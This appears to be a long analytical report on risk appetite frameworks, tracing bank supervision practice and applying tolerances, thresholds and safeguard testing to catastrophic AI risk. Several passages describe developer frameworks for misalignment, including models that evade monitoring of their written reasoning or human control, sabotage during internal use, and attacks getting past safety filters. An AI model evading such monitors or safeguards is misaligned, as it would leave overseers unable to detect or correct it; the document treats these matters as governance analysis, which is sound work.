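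Part of the problem was that reports to boards rarely compared a risk with its limit, or explained how much capital the firm would need after a large loss and how management could restore it. Few boards were willing to add their separate limits together. Ten divisions could each stay within a $300 million limit and together lose $3 billion in a bad year, which might be more than the firm could bear. Many statements also didn't specify what should happen when a limit was breached. Many firms made matters worse by setting their bonus pools as a simple percentage of revenue, whatever risks the staff had taken to earn it.

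A year later, supervisors met directors and executives at fourteen firms for the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Developments in Risk Appetite Frameworks and IT Infrastructure* (2010). Most of the firms now had a risk appetite statement, but more than half reported that theirs had been in effect for a year or less. Most boards still accepted whatever information management chose to give them. The group's wider supervisory work found that few firms could add up their exposures within one business day, and that some needed days or weeks, which left their boards without the current figures needed to enforce a firm-wide limit.

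Some firms reported decisions that their appetite statements had changed. One required its board and senior managers to understand every risk, so it left a profitable business that they did not understand. That business later caused large losses at other firms. Another firm halved its stock of subprime assets, which depended on loans to borrowers with weak credit, because its framework called for shrinking activities outside its main business. These examples are encouraging, but the firms supplied them, and a firm that had left a business just before it boomed would have had little reason to mention it.

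### The Financial Stability Board's principles

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulation among the G20 economies. Its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) gave supervisors and firms a common set of definitions. Risk capacity, appetite and limits mean much the same as in other industries, but the FSB's definitions are more specific for banks. The constraints on a firm's risk capacity include its technology, expertise and obligations to customers, as well as capital rules. Limits divide the firm's risk appetite among business lines, legal entities and categories of risk. The FSB also defines a risk profile as an assessment of how much risk the firm is carrying at a particular time.

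The FSB avoided the term "risk tolerance" because writers use it in different ways, but it wants a risk appetite statement to give the maximum level for each important risk, which is in effect a tolerance. The FSB usefully includes expertise in risk capacity, so a bank with plenty of capital can still exceed its capacity if nobody there knows how to value what it is buying.

The FSB says a statement should record the assumptions behind the firm's plans and be linked to its strategy, capital planning and pay schemes. It should contain measures of loss that the firm can divide among its businesses and add up again. It should explain in words why the firm accepts or avoids certain risks. The firm should use stress tests to find out which events could push it beyond its appetite. Limits should be specific and easy to monitor, and a firm should not simply copy them from competitors or use the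 regulatory minimum.

The principles divide the work as follows:

- The board approves the framework, compares the risk profile with the agreed levels, and makes sure that someone deals with breaches. It also obtains an independent assessment of the framework.
- The chief executive proposes the appetite with the chief risk officer and chief financial officer, and makes sure that they translate it into limits. The chief executive also sets the policy for telling the board and the supervisor about serious breaches.
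- The chief risk officer monitors the limits independently of the businesses, and promptly tells the board and chief executive about any breach that could take the whole firm over its appetite.
- The chief financial officer builds the appetite into budgets and pay.
- Business-line heads manage the risks in their own units, keep within their limits, report breaches promptly, and must not interfere with the risk officer's work.

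Internal auditors or other independent reviewers then check whether the firm finds and reports its breaches. The weak point in this scheme is that the FSB gives the chief executive, the risk officer, the finance officer and the business-line heads the duty to act on large exposures in almost the same words, so a bank that copied the list would still have to decide who acts first.

The FSB also tells supervisors to look for evidence, for example in board minutes, that a board did more than rubber-stamp management's proposal. In some firms, senior managers approved the statement and the board merely "noted" it. The FSB found that boards that approved the statement themselves tended to understand it better.

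### How supervisors adopted the idea

In the United States, the OCC began pressing large banks for stronger risk management in 2010 and turned this informal programme into written guidelines in 2014. The final text (OCC, 2014) cites the FSB's principles and its earlier review of risk governance. The guidelines, which the OCC (2023) lists among its regulations, have separate sections on the risk appetite statement, limits for front-line units, and monitoring. The risk appetite statement should include qualitative statements and quantitative limits, and the board or its risk committee should approve it at least once a year. If a bank does not meet the guidelines, the OCC can require a plan to correct the problem.

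The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, said in its 2015 principles on corporate governance that a risk appetite statement should set the boundaries for a bank's strategy and affect daily decisions. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, reviewed their governance the same year. In a 2016 statement, it concluded that many were still far from international best practice and asked them to cover non-financial risks as well as financial ones. In July 2024 the ECB consulted on a guide to governance and risk culture meant to replace that statement.

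Insurers in the European Union have followed a similar system, Solvency II, since 2016. Its capital requirement is meant to let an insurer survive all but the worst year in 200. Each insurer must carry out an own risk and solvency assessment, in which it works out how much capital it needs given its risks, its strategy and the risk tolerance limits it has approved. It must also check whether its risks differ from the assumptions behind the official requirement. For example, if the standard calculation assumes that floods in different regions are largely independent, an insurer whose customers all live along one river may need more capital.

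The insurer repeats the assessment regularly, and without delay after any significant change in its risks, and reports the results to its supervisor. The core principles of the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which apply worldwide, also call for this kind of assessment and for a risk appetite statement backed by more detailed limits.

### From a capital ratio to a bond desk

In this invented example, a bank has $26 billion of capital, which is mainly shareholders' money that can absorb losses. It has $200 billion of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. Its capital ratio is therefore 13 per cent. The supervisor requires 10 per cent, so the bank could lose $6 billion before reaching the limit of its capacity. The board sets the appetite at a ratio of no less than 12 per cent, which leaves room for losses of $2 billion, ignoring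 profits and tax.

Management uses a stress test to estimate what each business would lose in a severe recession with rising interest rates. It then divides the $2 billion into limits on those losses. The limits are $1.2 billion for lending, $400 million for trading, and $200 million for failures of staff and systems. The chief executive keeps the remaining $200 million in reserve. The government-bond desk gets $60 million of the trading limit.

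Traders can't run a recession model before every purchase, so the risk team converts the $60 million into a figure they can check. In the stress test, interest rates rise by 2 percentage points, or 200 basis points, which lowers bond prices. The desk can therefore lose up to $60 million ÷ 200, or $300,000, for each basis point. If its bonds lose about 6 per cent of their value when rates rise by one percentage point, the desk can hold about $500 million of them.

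| Level | Boundary | Example of a breach | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading-desk limit | A loss of $300,000 per basis point | The desk holds $550 million of bonds and would lose $330,000 | The desk sells $50 million of bonds by the end of the day, and the risk team records the breach |
| Business-line limit | A loss of $400 million in the stress test | A new test puts trading's loss at $450 million | The head of trading cuts positions, or the chief executive releases $50 million from the reserve with the risk officer's agreement |
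| Early-warning level | A capital ratio of 12.5% | The bank has lost just over $1 billion | The risk officer halves the limits, the finance officer suspends share buybacks, and both report to the board |
| Risk appetite | A capital ratio of 12% | The bank has lost just over $2 billion | The board informs the supervisor and adopts a plan to raise capital or shrink the bank |
| Risk capacity | A capital ratio of 10% | The bank has lost just over $6 billion | The supervisor can restrict dividends and require further action |

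The risk officer halves the limits at the early-warning level because the old limits would let the bank lose $2 billion in a recession, and it has only $1 billion of room left. If the capital ratio fell to 12 per cent, the bank could bring it back to 12.5 per cent by raising $1 billion of capital or by cutting its risk-weighted assets from $200 billion to $192 billion.

The bank could also reach the boundary without losing money, by lending until its risk-weighted assets grew to about $217 billion. Its $26 billion of capital would then be 12 per cent of those assets. The board therefore has to check the growth plan against the risk appetite before approving it.

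Numerical limits can still make a firm seem safer than it is. The head of trading might set desk limits totaling $500 million, more than the firm is willing to lose, assuming that the desks will never all lose money at once. But they may all lose money in a crisis, which is why the FSB asks firms to consider how risks combine when they set limits.

A firm also has to be willing to refuse requests to raise a limit. At one firm that the Senior Supervisors Group interviewed in 2010, the business had breached its value-at-risk limit at the height of the crisis. Value at risk is the loss that a firm expects to exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in a hundred. The business asked the board for a higher limit, but the risk committee refused. The committee's chair then spoke to the chief risk officer every week until the exposure was back within the limit.

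Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, did the opposite. The Federal Reserve found in its review that the bank had breached its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 the bank changed an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits, which lowered the measured risk but not the actual risk. A risk appetite framework therefore needs to control changes to how risk is measured as strictly as changes to the limits. In the invented bank, neither the bond desk nor the head of trading should be able to change the stress test alone.

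### Risks with no natural unit

The bond desk's limit works because the bank can convert falling bond prices into lost capital. It has no similar way to put a number on the harm to a customer who has bought an unsuitable pension, or on the loss of public trust when the sale becomes public. It can count fines and compensation, but these often come years later and measure only what the harm cost the bank.

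The FSB still wants the appetite statement to cover conduct and reputation risks, with a boundary or indicator for each. In 2010 almost all of the fourteen firms tried to assess reputation risk, but they often struggled to quantify it. Some tracked headlines or paid for surveys, and about a third had a reputation risk committee. Several listed businesses or countries they would avoid, which was probably the most useful approach because anyone can check whether the firm has kept to the list.

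Most conduct risks can't be banned so simply, and statements about them can easily become slogans. Suppose a bank makes 2 million sales a year and wants to limit mis-selling, the sale of products that don't suit the customer. The risk team proposes a tolerance of 5 unsuitable sales in every 10,000. A lawyer points out that the bank would be agreeing in writing to mis-sell 1,000 products a year, and no director wants to defend that number in public. The board replaces the tolerance with a declaration of "zero tolerance" for mis-selling, which every director can support but which no longer helps anyone make a decision.

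Taken literally, zero tolerance would require the bank to stop selling, because no workforce makes 2 million sales without a mistake. The bank keeps selling, so employees learn that the words aren't meant literally, and the real tolerance becomes whatever their managers let pass. The bank also loses its early warning, since there is no level between perfect conduct and a breach. A branch manager who finds one bad sale has to report a violation of board policy, and so has an incentive to record it as a misunderstanding. Zero tolerance also doesn't help the bank decide how much to spend on preventing bad sales, because it is in breach whether it has 1,000 a year or ten.

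The phrase is reasonable as a rule about how the bank responds. A bank can promise to investigate every case it finds and to dismiss anyone who mis-sells deliberately. It still needs a numerical threshold for unintentional mistakes, and directors may find one easier to accept if it triggers action instead of permitting mistakes. For example, independent reviewers could check 10,000 randomly chosen sales each quarter. If they found more than five unsuitable sales, the head of retail would have to find the cause, and if they found more than ten, the bank would stop selling the product until it had fixed the problem. The bank would still compensate every affected customer.

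This is less precise than the bond desk's limit because reviewers may disagree about what counts as unsuitable, and a small unnecessary fee counts the same as a lost pension. But it gives the board something to monitor and a reason to act. Directors would have even stronger reasons to avoid writing down a number for AI catastrophe.

### How well the frameworks worked

The broadest early evidence comes from the Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on Risk Governance* (2013), published nine months before the FSB's principles. It covered 36 banks and broker-dealers that national authorities considered significant, according to the FSB's summary (2013). Supervisors judged the firms against common criteria. Nearly half did not meet all the criteria for the risk committee's responsibilities and for the risk management function. In emerging and developing economies, nearly 65 per cent fell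 short on the risk management function.

Firms' progress on risk appetite varied widely. Some had linked their appetite to budgets, pay and acquisitions, and could name decisions it had changed, such as simplifying their operations. Others had only a high-level framework that left out some subsidiaries or had no clear meaning for individual businesses. No country's supervisors specifically expected internal auditors to regularly assess risk governance across the whole firm.

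These findings are more reliable than the firms' own ratings from 2009, but they mostly concern whether firms had adopted good practices. The review did not compare losses between firms with strong and weak frameworks, so it is better evidence that banks had improved their procedures than that the procedures had made them safer.

Where the frameworks worked, they depended on loss data. Banks see loans default and prices move every day, so they can compare their estimates with what happens. Even banks, however, have little data on extreme losses. Many firms told the Senior Supervisors Group in 2009 that risk models based on a short period of past prices did not generate the extreme loss estimates they needed for planning. A bank can supplement the data with stress tests, but someone has to choose how severe to make them.

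Capital also gave banks a common unit for comparing risks, because possible losses on mortgages and bonds would reduce the same stock of capital. The Senior Supervisors Group described how firms could "borrow" part of one business's allowance for another without raising the total. In the example, the bank could move $50 million from lending to trading and stay within its $2 billion total. It could not sensibly exchange an allowance for bond losses for one for mis-sold pensions, because the board would then have to decide how much harm to customers to accept for a trading profit.

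The other condition was a supervisor who read the statement and could act on it. The FSB's review describes supervisors in Singapore checking every year how banks translated their appetite into limits, and supervisors in Hong Kong checking whether statements could lead to action. Elsewhere, several authorities met boards only once a year or when they saw a need. Some could impose fines but found it hard to do so, because the process was cumbersome or they lacked the will. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve concluded that its own supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly.

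In the United States, the OCC proposed on 23 December 2025 to raise the asset threshold for its guidelines from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would reduce the number of banks covered from 38 to eight, according to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026). The OCC wants to concentrate on the banks that pose the greatest risk and let smaller ones design frameworks that suit them. It could still apply the guidelines to a smaller bank if it judged the bank's operations highly complex or unusually risky (OCC, 2025). Other banks below the threshold could keep their risk appetite statements but would no longer have to meet the OCC's detailed standards for them.

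## Turning a tolerance for catastrophic AI harm into operating limits

A bank's board can set its own risk appetite partly because shareholders take the first losses. But an AI developer that sets a tolerance for epidemics or attacks on power grids is deciding how much risk other people will bear, including many who have never used its products.

### Who should set the level

Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the tolerance because they define it as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. No single company can keep that total within the limit, because its rivals add to it too. If ten developers each accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the public faces an annual chance of about 1 in 1,000.

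Aviation shows how a regulator can turn a public tolerance for accidents into a figure that engineers can use. Its limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours applies to each type of catastrophic system failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. According to regulators' guidance, serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible types of catastrophic system failure and gave each an equal share of that allowance. An engineer designing a rudder control can work to that share without deciding how safe flying should be.

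*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) also draws on nuclear power. Britain's nuclear regulator has a target that the chance of an accident killing 100 or more people should be below 1 in 100,000 a year at any one site, and a long-term objective of 1 in 10 million. Under the US regulator's safety goals, a plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. Nobody can measure that added risk directly, so the regulator also uses a more practical target that serious damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

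People from the nuclear and aviation industries met AI developers and officials at the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD blog post about the discussions, participants doubted that AI could have similar limits yet, because the systems are new, change constantly, have many uses and have caused few recorded incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a good argument for choosing a tolerance early, but it doesn't help much with measuring the risk. A reactor keeps roughly the same design for decades, and engineers can test its pumps and valves separately. Aviation regulators also had an accident record to start from.

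Governments have been slow to choose a tolerable level of risk. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a survey of 166 experts, says it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. Meanwhile, each model that developers release exposes the public to some risk. The case for having developers write down their tolerance is that outsiders can then challenge it.

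In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They think society, rather than developers alone, should decide where to set those limits. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they do not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

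### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues use "risk threshold" to mean a direct limit on acceptable risk. For example, it might limit how much a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. The capability thresholds in most safety frameworks refer only to what a model can do.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because risk thresholds refer directly to harm. Suppose two developers have models with the same score on a hacking test. One offers its model to 500 vetted security firms and the other to 50 million anonymous users. Both models cross the same capability threshold, but the second carries far more risk. A risk threshold also lets a company compare the risks of biological weapons and cyberattacks and spend money where it would prevent the most harm.

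The main drawback of risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably, whereas testers can measure many AI capabilities directly. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. The US nuclear regulator does something similar when it judges reactors by core damage instead of deaths among people living nearby. If risk estimates improve, companies could use them more directly.

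If a company doesn't set a risk threshold, later changes to its other thresholds are hard to judge. Between February and August 2026, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Thresholds need updating as evidence improves, but readers can't tell whether a new one allows more risk than the old one unless the company states how much risk each allows.

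### How a tolerance determines the strength of a safeguard

Campos and colleagues want developers to state a tolerance as a probability and an amount of harm per year. Where the harm is hard to quantify, a developer can describe a scenario and give its probability instead. One of their examples is at most a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

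The developer then divides the tolerance among the dangers its models create. A company that wants to improve its models' coding might accept more risk from cyberattacks and less from other dangers. Koessler and colleagues describe a precedent in US rocket launches, where a tolerance is split among three hazards.

As with the payments company's coding agent, the tolerance and the threshold for the key risk indicator (KRI) set the minimum for the key control indicator (KCI). Any two of the three determine the third, so a developer with a fixed safeguard could instead calculate how capable a model it can build without exceeding the tolerance. Campos and colleagues expect this to be the usual case, because developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks and can more easily vary what their models can do. They want a developer that can't reach the required KCI to halt development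 until it can.

Campos and colleagues use a fictional rule with made-up numbers to show how a risk tolerance can become an operating limit. If a model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions, the developer must maintain "security level 3", a grade of protection against theft of the model. This is supposed to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent a year. They acknowledge that links like this are still hard to establish. The rule also covers only one route to the harm, since protection against theft doesn't stop a paying customer from misusing the model. A real version would need another key control indicator for misuse.

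In a full calculation, again with invented numbers, a developer's board first defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 1,000 people and sets a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year for all the company's models together. This is ten times the British limit for a nuclear site, even though the British limit covers smaller accidents, so the board would have to justify the higher figure. The tolerance equals 10 in 100,000, of which the board allocates 4 to biological misuse, 3 to misalignment and 2 to cyberattack, and keeps 1 in reserve for dangers that nobody has listed.

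| Step for biological misuse | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance | 4/10 of 1 in 10,000 | 4 in 100,000 a year |
| Risk without safeguards | 2 attempts a year × 0.2% chance of catastrophe each | 0.4%, or 400 in 100,000 a year |
| Most the safeguards may miss | 4 ÷ 400 | 1% of attempts |
| Target with a safety margin | Half of 1% | 0.5% of attempts |
| Clean trials needed | 3 ÷ 0.005 | 600 |

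An attempt means a serious effort to make a weapon with the model's help, and the 0.2 per cent is how much the model adds to the chance of success. Experts estimated this figure for a model with a certain score on a test of laboratory skills, and that score becomes the KRI threshold. If a new model scores higher, the company has to repeat the calculation before releasing the model.

The 600 trials come from the rule of three, and they have to be independent. If one staged attack in the 600 gets through, the result supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 0.8 per cent. That is still within the tolerance but uses up part of the margin. The company could fix the weakness and start the trials again. If it left the safeguard alone, it would need about 950 trials in total, with no second miss, to support 0.5 per cent.

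Engineers need limits they can check during a working day. The 0.5 per cent has to cover every way an attempt could get through, including traffic that never reaches the filter. If the filter misses 0.3 per cent of the attempts it sees, that leaves about 0.2 per cent for attempts that bypass it. If attempts are spread evenly over time, the filter can be off for about 17 hours a year. An engineer on call can keep to that limit, but she couldn't apply "4 in 100,000". The limit holds only if attackers don't know when the filter is off. To support the 0.3 per cent, the company would also need 1,000 trials of the filter alone without a miss.

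The estimate of two attempts a year is much weaker than the test results, because attackers hide and failed attempts rarely become public. If the true number is 20, the risk without safeguards is 4 per cent a year, and safeguards that miss 0.5 per cent leave a risk of 20 in 100,000. That is five times the allowance for biological misuse and twice the tolerance for the whole company, although the safeguards have passed every test. Getting back within the allowance with the same margin would require safeguards that miss only 0.05 per cent, which would take 6,000 clean trials to support. If the estimate were instead ten times too high, with one attempt every five years, 60 trials would be enough.

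The company would learn more by investigating suspicious accounts to find out how many people are trying than by running more trials against the original target, which wouldn't reveal this mistake. Campos and colleagues also want developers to monitor signs from outside the company, such as growing criminal use of language models, which could show that an estimate like this one is out of date.

### What developers say they will accept

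The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for frontier developers. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes safety frameworks as a way to keep risks "within tolerable levels". Defining a tolerable level requires both an amount of harm and a probability, but developers have been much more willing to publish the amount of harm.

OpenAI has published two thresholds for severe harm. Its Frontier Governance Framework, released in May (OpenAI, 2026), covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The company's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still calls the foundation of its approach, starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so its financial threshold is at least a hundred times higher. Neither definition specifies how likely such an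 event may be, so an event with a one in ten chance a year and one with a one in a million chance could both count as "severe" harm.

In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", it will not deploy the model without further safeguards. But the section on accepting risk gives no probability for that level. It describes a judgement based on all the evidence, using safety margins and three tiers of capability. For cyberattacks, the tiers range from a model that offers help anyone could find publicly to one that can attack well-defended targets by itself.

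OpenAI is stricter about uncertainty. It treats the result of a one-time test of a model's abilities as a minimum, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, announced that Astra was its first model to meet the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. Crossing a KRI threshold should trigger a response in this way. If OpenAI also stated a tolerance, outsiders would know how many attacks the stronger safeguards are allowed to miss.

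For misalignment, the tiers describe what a model is capable of doing. OpenAI's second tier for loss of control includes a model that can reliably evade detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. In the third tier, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for risks from AI self-improvement. A developer with a third-tier model would have no trustworthy miss rate for the calculation above, so it couldn't show that it was within any tolerance.

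Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework also called its approach to misalignment "exploratory". It set warning levels for a model's ability to use reasoning to get around human control. At the lower level, it suggested automatic monitoring of the model's written reasoning. For models that can reason in ways people can't monitor, it said more safeguards might be needed and research on them was continuing. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added reviews of large-scale internal use for models that could greatly speed up AI research. The reviews improve oversight at the stage where sabotage could do the most damage, but they don't set an acceptable chance of sabotage.

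Commitment 4 of the EU's Code of Practice requires a company to define measurable tiers for each severe risk, based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. The company may add estimates of risk, or use other criteria where tiers don't suit. It must explain how it decides that a risk is acceptable, leave a margin for weaknesses in its tests and safeguards, and go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Regulators can question the company's justification, but the company still chooses the level of risk it accepts, so the Code doesn't provide the public tolerance that Campos and colleagues want.

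### Rules that depend on competitors

A clear limit constrains a company less if the company can relax it when a rival behaves badly. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

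The clause makes some sense for misuse. If criminals can get the same help from an unprotected model elsewhere, a strict filter prevents less harm than it used to. The argument doesn't carry over to misalignment, because a rival's badly controlled model does not make anyone else's model less likely to sabotage its developer, and a second badly controlled model adds to the danger.

Koessler and colleagues warn against using competitors' models as the baseline for acceptable risk. If each new model is allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one on the market, the risk from a new model can rise almost tenfold in 24 releases without any company taking a large step. Companies can avoid this by using the level of risk without AI, or the level on a fixed date, as the baseline.

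Anthropic's clause for loosening its restrictions grew broader over time, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* for the Centre for the Governance of AI. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, allowed loosening only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. Under the second version, the company could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then press the US government to act.

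In the policy, Anthropic had also committed not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe unless its safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels", which many people read as a promise to pause. This worked like a tolerance without a number. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment. Several demanding safeguards, including protection against theft by foreign governments, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will adopt stronger measures if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works better at a similar cost, so comparison with rivals can also raise its standards.

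Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first is that total risk depends on all frontier developers, so if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies might take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The second is that the old rules gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Any tolerance that forces a company to stop creates the same incentive. One remedy is to have someone outside the research and product departments make the declaration.

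Critics replied that the pledge had been valuable because breaking it would have been embarrassing. Williams and Freund think its removal makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They expect a report that calls the risk too high but defends the release anyway to draw less public reaction than a pause would. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the new reports and safety goals that came with it. They say that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the removal in a broader case against the company, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

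Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the new policy more favourably, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. That seems reasonable, but being honest about competition didn't require Anthropic to give up a stated level of risk. It could have published the level it considers acceptable and reported each time it exceeded that level.

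Both companies have since slowed down without such a pledge. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next models by at least six weeks, to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a precaution and said that no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. OpenAI had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, which hurt its competitive position. It complained that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom. These decisions are evidence that a developer will sometimes stop without a binding promise. But outsiders could not have predicted the decisions from a published limit, and still don't know what would lead to another.

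Shared limits would also need a shared measure. OpenAI proposes starting with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests. InfoCom reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between developers and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores also come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Even a perfect measure would only be a key risk indicator, and governments would still have to decide how much risk a given score should represent.

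### Whether the numbers are false precision

The 0.5 per cent target in the example rests on a guess about how many people will try to make a weapon, but it looks scientific, and managers may forget the guess. They can also loosen the target by changing the guess. Cutting the estimate from two attempts a year to one lets the safeguards miss twice the share of attacks and reduces the number of trials from 600 to 300. According to the OECD blog post, participants at the Paris summit also warned that a probability can hide how far a threshold depends on value judgements.

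Campos and colleagues argue that a developer's choice of safeguards implies a tolerance even if the developer never states one. Suppose a company refuses to publish a number and releases a model with safeguards that miss 5 per cent of attacks. If the risk of catastrophe without safeguards is 0.4 per cent a year, the company has accepted a 1 in 5,000 chance of catastrophe a year.

This answer is right about the choice but doesn't improve the estimate. If the true number of attempts could be ten times higher or lower, the same safeguards imply a chance anywhere from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500, and the company doesn't know where in that range the risk it has accepted lies.

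The objection about false precision applies more to a developer's risk estimate than to its tolerance. A tolerance is a decision, like a speed limit. A limit of 50 kilometres an hour isn't falsely precise just because nobody can prove that 50 is the correct number. But the estimate, like a speedometer reading, can be wrong. A board can therefore state its tolerance exactly and still insist on seeing the estimate as a range.

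In the example, the range runs from 0.2 to 20 in 100,000 a year, and the allowance is 4. The board could require the top of the range to fall within the allowance. The safeguards could then miss no more than 0.1 per cent of attempts, and supporting that figure would take 3,000 trials without a miss. If the company can't achieve that, the board has to hold the model back or record that it may be accepting five times the risk it said it would.

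## How key risk indicators are designed

A company can't repeat a full risk calculation every week, but it can watch key risk indicators (KRIs) in between. Banks did much of the work on designing KRIs, which they used to track operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021) is the latest version of standards that date from 2003. Two guides explain the design steps in more detail. *Key Risk Indicators* (2010) comes from the Institute of Operational Risk, a professional body, and *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management* (2010) is a paper by Beasley, Branson and Hancock that COSO commissioned.

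### Working back from a loss

Beasley and colleagues start with a past loss and trace it through intermediate events to its root causes. The closer a signal is to the root cause, the more time managers have to act. One of their examples is a company that might break the terms of its loans. Falling sales and a shortage of cash would come shortly before the breach, while trouble in its customers' industries would come earlier. Another is a buffet restaurant chain that watches petrol prices, because families eat out less when fuel is expensive.

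Early signals are also less reliable. Petrol prices can rise without keeping anyone at home, whereas a company running out of cash is almost certainly in trouble, so it makes sense to pick a signal for each step.

The table does this for an invented bank that sometimes sends customers' money to the wrong account. Its payments team is short-staffed, so people rush the second check that should catch mistakes.

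| Step in the scenario | Signal | Kind of indicator |
|---|---|---|
| The team has too few trained staff | Share of posts that are vacant | KRI, leading |
| Staff rush the second check | Share of checks that take under ten seconds | Key control indicator (KCI), leading |
| Money goes to the wrong account | Number of wrong-account payments a month | KRI, lagging |
| The bank tries to get the money back | Share of cases it resolves within two days, against a target of 90% | Key performance indicator (KPI), lagging |

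Leading indicators change before a loss occurs, and lagging indicators change afterwards. A key performance indicator (KPI) measures results against a target. These labels depend partly on who is using the number. The Institute of Operational Risk gives the example of the number of trades not yet confirmed with the other party. For the team that confirms trades, this number shows how well a control is working. For the dealers it is a measure of performance, and for the settlement team it is a risk indicator, because unconfirmed trades are more likely to fail. *Six steps for preventive KRIs* argues that a failing control is a good early warning, so firms often already have useful KRIs under another name.

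Managers usually want leading indicators, but the Institute thinks truly leading ones are rare. Extending a trend line doesn't create one, because it assumes nothing else will change. Collecting data also takes time. If the bank reports each month's figures in the middle of the next month, a mistake made on the first day of the month is already six weeks old when managers see it.

Beasley and colleagues suggest starting with the company's five to ten biggest risks and asking each risk owner for one or two KRIs. They warn that experts in a business unit may prefer the measures they already use to better ones that would need more work.

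### Checking the data

The people who supply and use an indicator's data have to agree on what counts before anyone collects it. A bank, for example, must decide whether to include a payment that it recalls within an hour, and whether a mistake belongs to the month it happened or the month someone found it. If two branches decide differently, their totals will not be comparable.

The Institute generally prefers percentages and ratios to raw counts, because managers can interpret them without knowing the size of the business. But a ratio can hide a rise in the number of errors. If the bank makes 40,000 payments a month and sends four to the wrong account, the error rate is one in 10,000. If it doubles its payments and the rate stays the same, eight payments a month go to the wrong account, so the bank should report both the rate and the count.

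Beasley and colleagues point out that the people who manage a risk are the least objective source of data about it, though sometimes the only one. The Institute wants the figures checked independently before they reach management. It also advises companies to start with a few indicators and collect the data by hand, since many have paid for automatic links to their computer systems, wrongly assuming that their indicators would never change.

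### Where to set the threshold

The Institute recommends collecting at least six months of data, and preferably a year's, before setting a threshold. The company then looks at the historical range and decides what level would concern it. This is a reasonable start, but it doesn't show how often the indicator would reach that level by chance.

If mistakes happen independently and at a steady average rate, their monthly number follows the Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly k mistakes in a month is

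P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ ÷ k!

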